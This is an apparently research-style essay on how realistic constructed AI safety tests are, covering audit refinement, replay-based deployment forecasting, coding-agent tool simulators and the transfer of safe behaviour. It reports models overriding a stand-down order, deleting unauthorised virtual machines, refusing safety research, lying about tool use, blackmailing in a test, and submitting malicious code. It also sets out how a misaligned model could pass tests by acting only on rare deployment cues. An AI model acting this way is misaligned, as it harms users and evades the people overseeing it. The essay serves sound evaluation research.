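| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. DISH with four rounds of revision gave the highest win rate for all five targets in the coding scenarios, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was only 9%.

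To test whether DISH improved the win rate only because the judge saw a genuine system prompt, the researchers removed the scaffold's prompt, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts before judging. The gains mostly persisted, so DISH must also have made the rest of the episode look more real, perhaps because the target behaved more as it would in that product. The gain disappeared only for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its gain had come from the scaffold's own text.

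Another experiment compared revising a draft with generating more drafts. For Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. The critic seems to identify specific flaws that the auditor can remove, whereas new drafts from the same auditor tend to repeat them.

Because critique refinement uses so much computation, the researchers also tested whether ordinary Petri could do as well with a similar amount. They gave it 235 turns instead of 30 and let it roll back and try different approaches. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most realistic of the resulting conversations won 18% of fresh comparisons, against 28% for critique refinement. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the extra turns produced no clear gain in realism. However, the worst conversation from each long audit showed more concerning behaviour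 than the critique-refined one, so a developer who only wants examples of bad behaviour may do better with more attempts than with more realistic ones.

### Losing the hazard

Most real episodes contain no hazard, so a procedure that makes every move look more like deployment also tends to remove the hazard. For example, if the backup of a huge table is only a few kilobytes, a critic could reasonably suggest a more typical size, leaving the auditor with a realistic migration that has nothing wrong in it.

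Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this with a model that scored how well each audit carried out its intended scenario. Over the sixteen rounds of revision for Sonnet 4.6, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. In an earlier version of the method with Opus 4.7 as the target, it fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The score fell further within the long ordinary audits. Their first conversation averaged 0.85 to 0.88, but those from the fourth onwards scored only about 0.43 to 0.52, partly because the auditor treated the job as finished and began to experiment.

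In the main experiment, the score fell most for GPT-5.5. Copies of GPT-5.5 acted as target, critic and selector, so the researchers replaced each in turn with Opus 4.8. The score recovered only when they replaced the critic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the aim of the specific scenario in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also tended to give the auditor a complete new draft to paste in, but forbidding this did not help.

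The drift occurred despite three safeguards. The critic had instructions not to contradict the scenario, the auditor received a reminder during every move, and halfway through the audit both were told to get on with the test.

Lost hazards do not explain all the gains in realism. When the researchers kept only the scenarios whose score fell by at most half a point out of ten, critique refinement still beat ordinary Petri. However, nobody compared these scores with human ratings. For a hazard as concrete as the failed backup, a developer can use a simple script to reject any revision in which the file is no longer far smaller than the table.

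### Why the targets' behaviour changed in opposite directions

Petri's score for concerning behaviour rose under critique refinement for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the audits of the Claude models and GPT-5.5 had nevertheless all changed in the same way. The user's harmful intent was less obvious, the temptation arrived later, and the audits were longer. The share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

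The models responded differently to these changes. Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to comply with harmful requests that looked like routine work. In one scenario, it was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary version, the system prompt said this openly, the user asked bluntly for MDMA, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the revised version, the system prompt resembled a normal online shop's, and the user wrote like a customer who wanted reliable sellers. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and ranked the sellers, and did not object until the next turn.

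Part of the increase for Opus 4.8 came from false reports about its own work. In one long audit, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The short ordinary audits had offered few opportunities for such reports.

GPT-5.5's high scores had come mostly from drastic actions nobody had requested. As a power station's monitoring system, it discovered excess emissions and a cover-up, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the revised version, the station had not exceeded its permit, a manager was available and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stop. It raised one authorised alert and referred the rest to management.

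The revised scenario gave GPT-5.5 less reason to act drastically, so these results do not show that it behaves better when it believes a situation is real. Its score fell by almost the same amount among audits that carried out their scenario well, so complete loss of the hazard was not the main cause, but a milder hazard could have been. To isolate the effect of realism, a developer would have to keep the hazard and the pressure constant and change only the tells.

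### Adding a constructed turn to a real history

Replay avoids many of these tells because the developer constructs only the end of the episode. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a model chooses where to cut each real session so that the new scenario follows naturally, and the auditor then continues in the user's tone. The win rate was 0.42 with the real history and 0.29 without it, using the same scenarios and auditor instructions, so the invented opening was an important tell.

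Targets raised the possibility of a test in 5 of the 900 continued sessions and 1 of the 100 real ones. Three of the five cases came from a scenario in which the agent must edit a file that turns out to be read-only. The hazard itself prompted suspicion there, as Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock was part of a test.

The three scenarios had nearly equal realism win rates, but agents misbehaved in 1% to 94% of audits, depending on the scenario and the model. Agents used a colleague's login details in at most 6% of audits. Similar win rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will misbehave.

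LURE (Live-Usage Replay Evaluations), a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), constructs even less. It replays a real agent session and appends a single request that tests the model's alignment. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the resulting tests approach the realism of genuine conversations. A single message leaves little room for contradictions, but it also limits which hazards a developer can add. The developer could add a user's request to drop the production table, but not a backup that reports success and leaves a nearly empty file, because the agent has to discover that through its tools.

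## Testing realism by forecasting behaviour in deployment

Win rates and feature counts measure how a state looks. A developer can test whether a model acts in reconstructed states as it would in real ones by using those states to predict how often a new model will misbehave, then releasing the model and counting how often it does. OpenAI has taken this approach furthest. Its researchers described an early version, called production evaluations, in December 2025. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that this earlier research could predict whether a rate of misbehaviour would rise very sharply. OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In June, Williams and colleagues published the full procedure, called deployment simulation, and compared its forecasts with what happened.

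Deployment simulation relies on replay, the construction method that stays closest to deployment. Good results therefore don't show that states invented by a model or edited by a developer are realistic.

### How deployment simulation works

Let X be the new model and Y the model already in use. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it.
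2. Have X write the next response in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new responses for types of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions, and have a grader model label every response. The share of responses labelled with a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, apply the same graders to X's real traffic and compare the rates.

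Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X continues conversations from model Y's deployment. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 responds to messages people had sent to GPT-5.2. The method relies on the rate of a misbehaviour in this simulation, r(5.4 → 5.2), being about equal to its rate once GPT-5.4 is in use, r(5.4).

X writes only one response per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The main results use about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They exclude business accounts, coding sessions in Codex and conversations with attached files, so they mostly cover chats in which the model may use a tool such as a browser. Forecasting the behaviour of an agent that makes forty tool calls during a database migration is harder.

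### The GPT-5.4 forecast

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call. They registered their forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release. The new forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes.

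To measure the error, they divide the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. That was also the median error across the GPT-5 releases studied, according to OpenAI. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast error |
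|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. For the last three rows, the developer's forecasts would have been more accurate if they had assumed no change.

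That assumption was the harder of two baselines to beat. Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. The scoring rule penalises a forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, so errors on common misbehaviour count most. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have lost by a wide margin if lying about tools were excluded. Because the result depends so heavily on these two categories, the test can't settle which method is better.

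The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. Williams and colleagues suggest that their simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. But splitting the categories this way makes the simulation look better in the first group, because the no-change forecast is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 there. The developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

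The other baseline was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For each of the test's nine content categories, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three earlier models' test scores to their real rates, then used GPT-5.4's score to predict its rate. Deployment simulation gave the closer prediction in 6 of the 9 categories. The p-value was 0.047, but they had corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

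The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, it was right in 12 of the 13 cases where a content category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for the difficult conversations. Three of the difficult conversations' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any test conversation. For smaller changes, both methods were little better than chance, with the simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult conversations in 9.

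### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from production, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a third set of responses, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

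r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

Within each factor, the numerator and denominator use the same model. In the first factor they differ only in the environment, so it measures the environment error. In the second they differ only in the source of the conversation prefixes, so it measures the prefix error. These errors can offset each other, so if the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

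With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5. Calculator hacking (passing off calculations in the browser as searches) had a total error of 21, so its environment error must have been at least 21/2.5, or about 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate the responses and the software that serves real users. Calculator hacking also depends on a tool, so a small difference in how the replay environment presented the browser could plausibly have changed how often the model misused it. The prefixes mattered less, probably because people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things they had asked GPT-5.2 a few months earlier. A new model with new tools could attract quite different requests, and the same method would then have a larger prefix error.

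More recent prefixes may improve the forecasts. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts during a deployment may explain some of the weekly variation.

The same-model comparison is useful to anyone who constructs states because it doesn't require a new release. A developer can run the agent already in use on reconstructed states and check whether it misbehaves as often as it did in the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median environment error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

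OpenAI now also forecasts changes in behaviour by comparing simulations of the old and new models. If the simulated environment halves the rate of a behaviour for both models, the predicted relative change is still correct. This works only if the environment affects both models equally, and calculator hacking shows how strongly an environment can affect one specific behaviour.

Improving the simulation can make earlier forecasts hard to check. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after releasing GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its published forecasts for that model. A developer who wants a track record should keep running the old simulation alongside the new one for at least one release.

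### Whether the model takes simulated traffic for a test

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations as real use or evaluation. It had written the responses in all of them, but each classification started from a fresh context. It labelled 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of simulated traffic as evaluations. It did the same for between 98.9% and 100% of conversations in each of six groups of traditional tests, which included safety tests and ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks.

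The model's reasoning mostly pointed to obvious features of the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The big gap therefore shows how easy traditional tests are to spot. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are weaker evidence of realism than they seem, because a simulated conversation is real up to its final response. Nobody asked the model to tell the two apart, and the rates could match even if it was reacting to different things in each.

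The results were similar for the model's private reasoning. In 0.018% of real responses and 0.007% of simulated ones, GPT-5.2 mentioned that its alignment was being evaluated, so the simulated rate of this suspicion was slightly too low. With about 300,000 responses in each group, the difference is roughly 54 cases against 21, which is too large to be chance.

A later coding simulation had the opposite problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so OpenAI puts more weight on a realism win rate of 42.6%. But a win rate measures what a judge can detect, so it doesn't show how often the target model suspected an evaluation. A direct comparison is missing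 the rate at which GPT-6 Astra mentions evaluation in its own real coding traffic. If that rate is also near 10%, the simulation matches deployment in this respect.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Coding agents make replay much harder because each response can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a second model has to make up the results. Williams and colleagues tested such a simulator on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees and gave it four aids:

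- **The original session.** If the new agent repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt one. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator has a copy in a container, including files that the developer had not yet committed. It can actually run commands that need nothing from outside the container.
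- **A database of past calls and results.** This shows the simulator what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

In the migration, the simulator could actually make the agent's edits to the scripts. The production database would be outside the container, so the simulator would have to make up the result of the backup. If the backup had failed in the original session, the simulator could copy the misleading success message and tiny file size from that session.

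A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The simulated version won 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and 49.5%, almost exactly half, with all four. Each aid that Williams and colleagues tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

The 49.5% result is less conclusive than it looks. Both versions share a real prefix, so the comparison tests only the final turn, not whether anyone could convincingly invent the history before it. GPT-5.4 also served as both simulator and judge, and a model may miss flaws that it tends to produce itself, such as log messages that are a little too helpful. Over eight rounds, agents had also rewritten the simulator's instructions to fool the judge more often, and the judge's instructions to detect simulated turns. This makes the judge harder to fool than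 an untuned one, but it also fits the simulator to that particular judge. A judge from another company, or a classifier trained on labelled sessions, would be a better final test.

Later figures are somewhat lower. The simulated version won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for both. The judge, the agent and the sessions had all changed, so it isn't clear whether the figures fell because the newer judge was better at detecting simulation.

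An average win rate may also hide the cases that matter most for safety. The original session provides the least information for the simulation when the new agent acts differently from the old one, for example by dropping the table when the old agent stopped because the backup file was tiny.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour is a better test of the tool simulator than a judge's opinion. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report an equivalence test.

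The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts an action as serious, or severity 3, if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began to use the model, monitoring found a rise of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them, which may have erased unsaved work.

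Of the published forecasts, this one is the closest to the failed backup, and it got the direction right. However, some of its prefixes came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not a pure forecast.

In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned evaluation. However, OpenAI identifies misbehaviour in these simulations by judging the model's reasoning, and it found separately that GPT-6 Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its reasoning than earlier models did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

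### WildChat in place of private traffic

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat's public conversations from 2023 and 2024 could be used instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final response in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

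*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Given prefixes from WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in deployment, although the conversations predate that behaviour by years. A prefix can therefore trigger a misbehaviour in a new model without containing it or even coming from a model capable of it.

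Forecasts from WildChat were far less accurate for six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that, since the average error over all the misalignment categories was only 3.6. The forecasts were worse for these categories because WildChat contains nothing like the fortieth step of a migration. About two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where long agent sessions are also uncommon, so the error could be even larger for coding agents.

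Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because Petri's audits are invented and target severe misbehaviour, while WildChat consists of ordinary requests. The WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that also governs severe cases, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. Either way, unrealistic states can be good enough to rank models but useless for predicting how often a particular failure will happen.

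### Why common misbehaviour is a poor guide to rare catastrophes

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new type of misbehaviour requires more cases than measuring a known one. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic covered about 700,000 conversations, and Williams and colleagues assumed that it would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the audit could rule out only new types that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. In a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, a failure has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if its true rate is about three in 100,000.

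The coding simulations are smaller. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged at that level in 54,218 tasks. By the rule of thumb used earlier for failed backups, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. At that rate, an agent would take about 55 such actions in a million tasks.

More data would help, but the forecasts are also checked in the wrong states. Suppose one coding task in 1,000 is a migration and one migration in 10,000 has a silently failed backup. A simulation of 54,218 tasks would contain 0.005 failed backups on average. Its results would almost certainly be the same whether the agent always dropped the table in that situation or never did. The overall rate of false claims about finished work could still match the rate in deployment exactly, because almost all of those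 claims come from ordinary tasks.

The replay environment could also be accurate for ordinary tasks and wrong for dangerous ones. A tool simulator that handles file edits well may still produce an unconvincing truncated backup, and comparing common misbehaviour would not reveal this flaw. Oversampling failed backups would solve the sampling problem but would not make the simulated backups more convincing. A new agent may also reach situations that its predecessor never did, for example because it persists after an error where the older one gave up, and prefixes from the older agent may not lead to those situations.

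## When a realism gap stops safe behaviour from carrying over

An agent can learn the right habit from states that any judge would recognise as constructed, and the wrong one from states that fool every judge. Whether safe behaviour transfers, meaning that it persists in deployment, depends on how the agent uses the differences between constructed and real states. The argument that a realism gap will undermine safety training has four premises:

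1. Constructed and real states differ in some feature.
2. The target model can detect that feature.
3. The model's behaviour depends on it.
4. Training rewarded this dependence or failed to correct it.

So the safe behaviour may be absent in deployment. If any premise is false for a given feature, the argument gives no reason to worry about that feature. Classifiers and win rates provide evidence only about whether a difference exists and how easily a model could detect it.

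### How well the premises hold up

Constructed and real states almost always differ in some way, and in many cases it is easy to show that the difference can be detected. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B separated test prompts from deployment prompts and classified current deception tests as test-like. Devbunova's work suggests that such probes may respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. That is a good objection to calling the result awareness, but it doesn't help the developer, because an agent's behaviour could depend on format just as easily.

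It is much less certain that a model's behaviour depends on recognising a constructed scene, and the direction of any effect seems to vary with what the model takes the scene to be. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined Gemini's reasoning in three tests of ethical behaviour. Gemini behaved unethically less often than average when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, but more often when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a prompt in its reasoning as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its safety. Both results are correlations, so a model already inclined to comply may have produced reasoning to match.

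Training can't correct safe behaviour that depends on a feature every constructed state shares, such as slightly too tidy logs, and it may encourage that dependence. OpenAI describes a model that chose its survey answers based on which would maximise its reward, and that used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. An agent that checks its backup because it expects a grade would pass in every training state, but might not check when it expects no grade.

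Removing examples in which the model mentions a test may not solve this. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers removed such examples before a short training run against scheming, and the model's awareness of evaluation still rose during the run. That doesn't prove that its behaviour came to depend on this awareness, but training can produce such a dependence. *Anton de la Fuente's Shortform* reports that Tim Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to treat mentions of "Wood Labs" as a sign of evaluation and to behave differently when it saw them.

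### The domain adaptation bound

A result from learning theory limits how much worse a rule can perform after a change of distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had in mind problems such as training a spam filter on one group's email and using it on another's. For the migration, let a rule h decide in each state whether to stop or proceed, and let its error be the share of states in which it decides wrongly. With P for constructed states and Q for deployment, their bound is:

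error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the error on P and the error on Q that any single rule can achieve. The divergence term, ½ d(P, Q), is the largest difference between how often two rules disagree on constructed states and how often they disagree on real ones, taken over all pairs of rules the model could learn.

The proof compares the trained rule with the best shared rule. On real states, the trained rule's error is at most the shared rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than their disagreement rate on constructed states, which is at most the sum of their errors on those states. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

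λ is large if the same decision is right in training and wrong in deployment. Suppose the graders always reward stopping, but a real company in an identical-looking situation would want the agent to proceed. No rule can then do well in both places. A comparison of the states would not reveal the problem, because the states match and only the correct action differs.

The bound can be far too pessimistic because it has to hold for every rule the model could have learned, including the worst. Ben-David and colleagues similarly criticize total variation distance, which "unnecessarily inflates the bound" by counting differences that no available rule would use. Their own divergence excludes those differences, but a large language model could learn a rule that uses almost any visible feature, so the bound may improve only slightly for such a model.

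Estimating the divergence from samples loosens the bound further, because the full theorem adds a term that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. Even with a VC dimension of only 1,000 and 10,000 states of each kind, that term is about 5.6, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also treats states as independent draws, but an agent's early actions determine which states it reaches later. The theorem is more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for certifying an agent.

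### A harmless tag and a dangerous rare cue

For a single cue, the effect on transfer is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of constructed states that contain the cue and q the share of deployment states that do. Let a be the rate of safe action when the cue is present and b the rate when it is absent. If the states are otherwise alike:

safe rate in constructed states − safe rate in deployment = (p − q) × (a − b)

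A classifier can pick up the first factor, the difference in how often the cue appears. It can't measure the second, the effect of the cue on behaviour. The table applies the formula to three agents facing failed backups:

| Agent | Cue in constructed states | Cue in deployment | Safe with cue | Safe without cue | Safe in constructed states | Safe in deployment | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
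| Ignores a "SIM" tag | 100% | 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Relies on the "SIM" tag | 100% | 0% | 98% | 60% | 98% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Reacts to a rare cue | 0% | 1% | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.505 |

In the first two rows, the developer has left the word "SIM" in every constructed system prompt, so a classifier separates constructed states from real ones perfectly, and the realism win rate could be as low as zero. The safe behaviour of an agent that ignores the tag still carries over fully, while an agent that relies on the tag acts unsafely in 40% of real failed backups. The bound is the same for both agents because they make the same errors in training. The possible rules include "always stop" and "stop if tagged", which agree on every constructed state and disagree on every real one. The divergence term is therefore 1, and the bound allows any error rate.

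The rare cue might be a live payment record that the agent can verify with a bank and the developer can't fake. It appears in 1% of real failed-backup states and in none of the constructed ones, and the agent drops the table whenever it sees it. The total variation distance is 0.01, so a test on 400 episodes would almost certainly not detect the difference. Results on the constructed states would predict 10 lost tables in 10,000 real failed backups, but the actual number would be about 110.

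The bound is almost exact here. Some rule is safe in every state, so λ is 0, and the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 110 in 10,000. Even a low average error is serious if each error destroys a company's orders.

*Deployment Awareness* describes how a misaligned model could deliberately use rare cues, behaving as intended by default and deviating only when confident that the situation was real. Even if it could recognise only 1% of deployment, it would pass every test without recognising any of them as tests. By contrast, a model that recognised 99% of tests but judged each episode in isolation would reveal its misalignment in the remaining 1%.

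A model could also misbehave at random, without relying on any cue, and more realistic tests would not help against this. If it misbehaved in one interaction in 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests cleanly, but would then misbehave hundreds of times a day in a deployment with millions of interactions a day.

These strategies require a model that has its own goals and can plan across many episodes. An ordinary gap in training can do similar damage without any planning. If no training state contains a live payment record, the agent gets no training on what to do when it finds one.

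### Which gaps are likely to matter

No study has trained agents on states with each kind of gap and compared the results, so any ranking of the gaps is partly a judgement. A reasonable first question is whether a competent engineer would consider the feature when deciding what to do.

**Cosmetic differences** are the least worrying, though a feature that looks cosmetic may still affect behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features independently across 11 test scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Changing the name of the tag around a model's reasoning had very little effect on misbehaviour. Instructions to pursue a goal, to avoid misaligned actions or to act independently had some of the largest effects, as did a conflict between the AI's goal and the humans'. But when the scenarios contained more irrelevant material, Anthropic's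 models misbehaved more often and Meta's less often, while Google's hardly changed. Adding clutter to make a migration look real could therefore change what some agents do.

**Missing options** are more serious. If the constructed migration never includes a person to ask, training can only reward the agent for dropping the table or refusing, and the agent gets no practice at asking. Google DeepMind tested Gemini on a number-guessing game with unreliable feedback, in which the model could cheat by opening the file that held the answer. Gemini cheated somewhat less when told it could give up and explain why, but it still cheated often. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that a model answering a questionnaire chooses from a few stated options, whereas an agent can use its tools in many ways. The paper argues that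 current alignment training has the same problem. The problem is smaller for constructed states with working tools, as long as the tools include a way to reach someone.

A constructed state can easily get the consequences of caution wrong, and the error can be hard to see in a transcript. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase, and failing to send it counts as misbehaviour. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead. Whether that was a failure depends on how much harm the delay would do. If delay does no harm in training, the agent has no reason to learn when to go ahead.

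The result can be needless refusal in ordinary work. Suppose that 100 of a million migrations have a failed backup, and that an agent stops in 98% of those and in 2% of the rest. It saves 98 tables and interrupts 19,998 sound migrations, or about 204 for each table saved. A test set of only failed backups would show just the 98%. Souly and colleagues observed needless caution in Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, which frequently refused to engage with safety research tasks. The ordinary cases in training and test sets should therefore include sound migrations that look alarming at first, and developers should report both the rate of legitimate work completed and the rate of harm avoided.

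**Hazards that are too obvious** can teach the agent too narrow a rule, even if it never suspects a test. Suppose an agent stops 99% of the time when the backup file is nearly empty, but only 50% of the time when the file is missing just its last few million rows. If all constructed failures are obvious but only 30% of real ones are, the agent stops 99% of the time in training but only 65% of the time in deployment. An obvious hazard can also make the scene look like a game. In a well-known blackmail scenario, an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe the AI within minutes, and the only person who could overrule him is on a flight. In Gemini's reasoning, this was a "classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail.

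The lack of real consequences is the riskiest gap for a developer to close. It would matter most for an agent that chose its actions by their results, and the evidence that current models do so is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that misbehaviour changed little when they varied whether it could achieve its purpose. They caution that their scenarios made this factor less prominent than threats or conflicts, and that they don't know what the models believed about whether misbehaviour would work.

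A model that expects its actions to have no consequences can also be dangerous when it is wrong. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to real software and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed, so convincing such a model that the consequences are real may not be enough to stop it.

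### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Tests have to be harmless, but a useful deployed agent needs some power to do harm. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. Making logs messier and hazards subtler doesn't remove it, so a capable model might still recognise a test or a training state because real danger is missing.

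*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* explains how a model could do this without finding a flaw in any particular log, by estimating how much work it would take to fake its situation. A single question about a failed backup takes almost no effort to write. Faking a working company takes much more, because its orders have to match customers' emails, bank records and public websites wherever the agent chooses to look. The developer has to get every relevant detail right because a single contradiction can reveal the test. Removing internet access only in tests makes the problem worse, because having access then suggests deployment.

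This argument assumes a capable, misaligned and strategic model, and its authors don't argue that such a model is likely. Their claim that the highest-stakes tasks will usually take the most resources to fake is a conjecture. The recent incidents also involve the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real systems after being told they had no internet access. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, so what it wrote may not reveal what it had detected.

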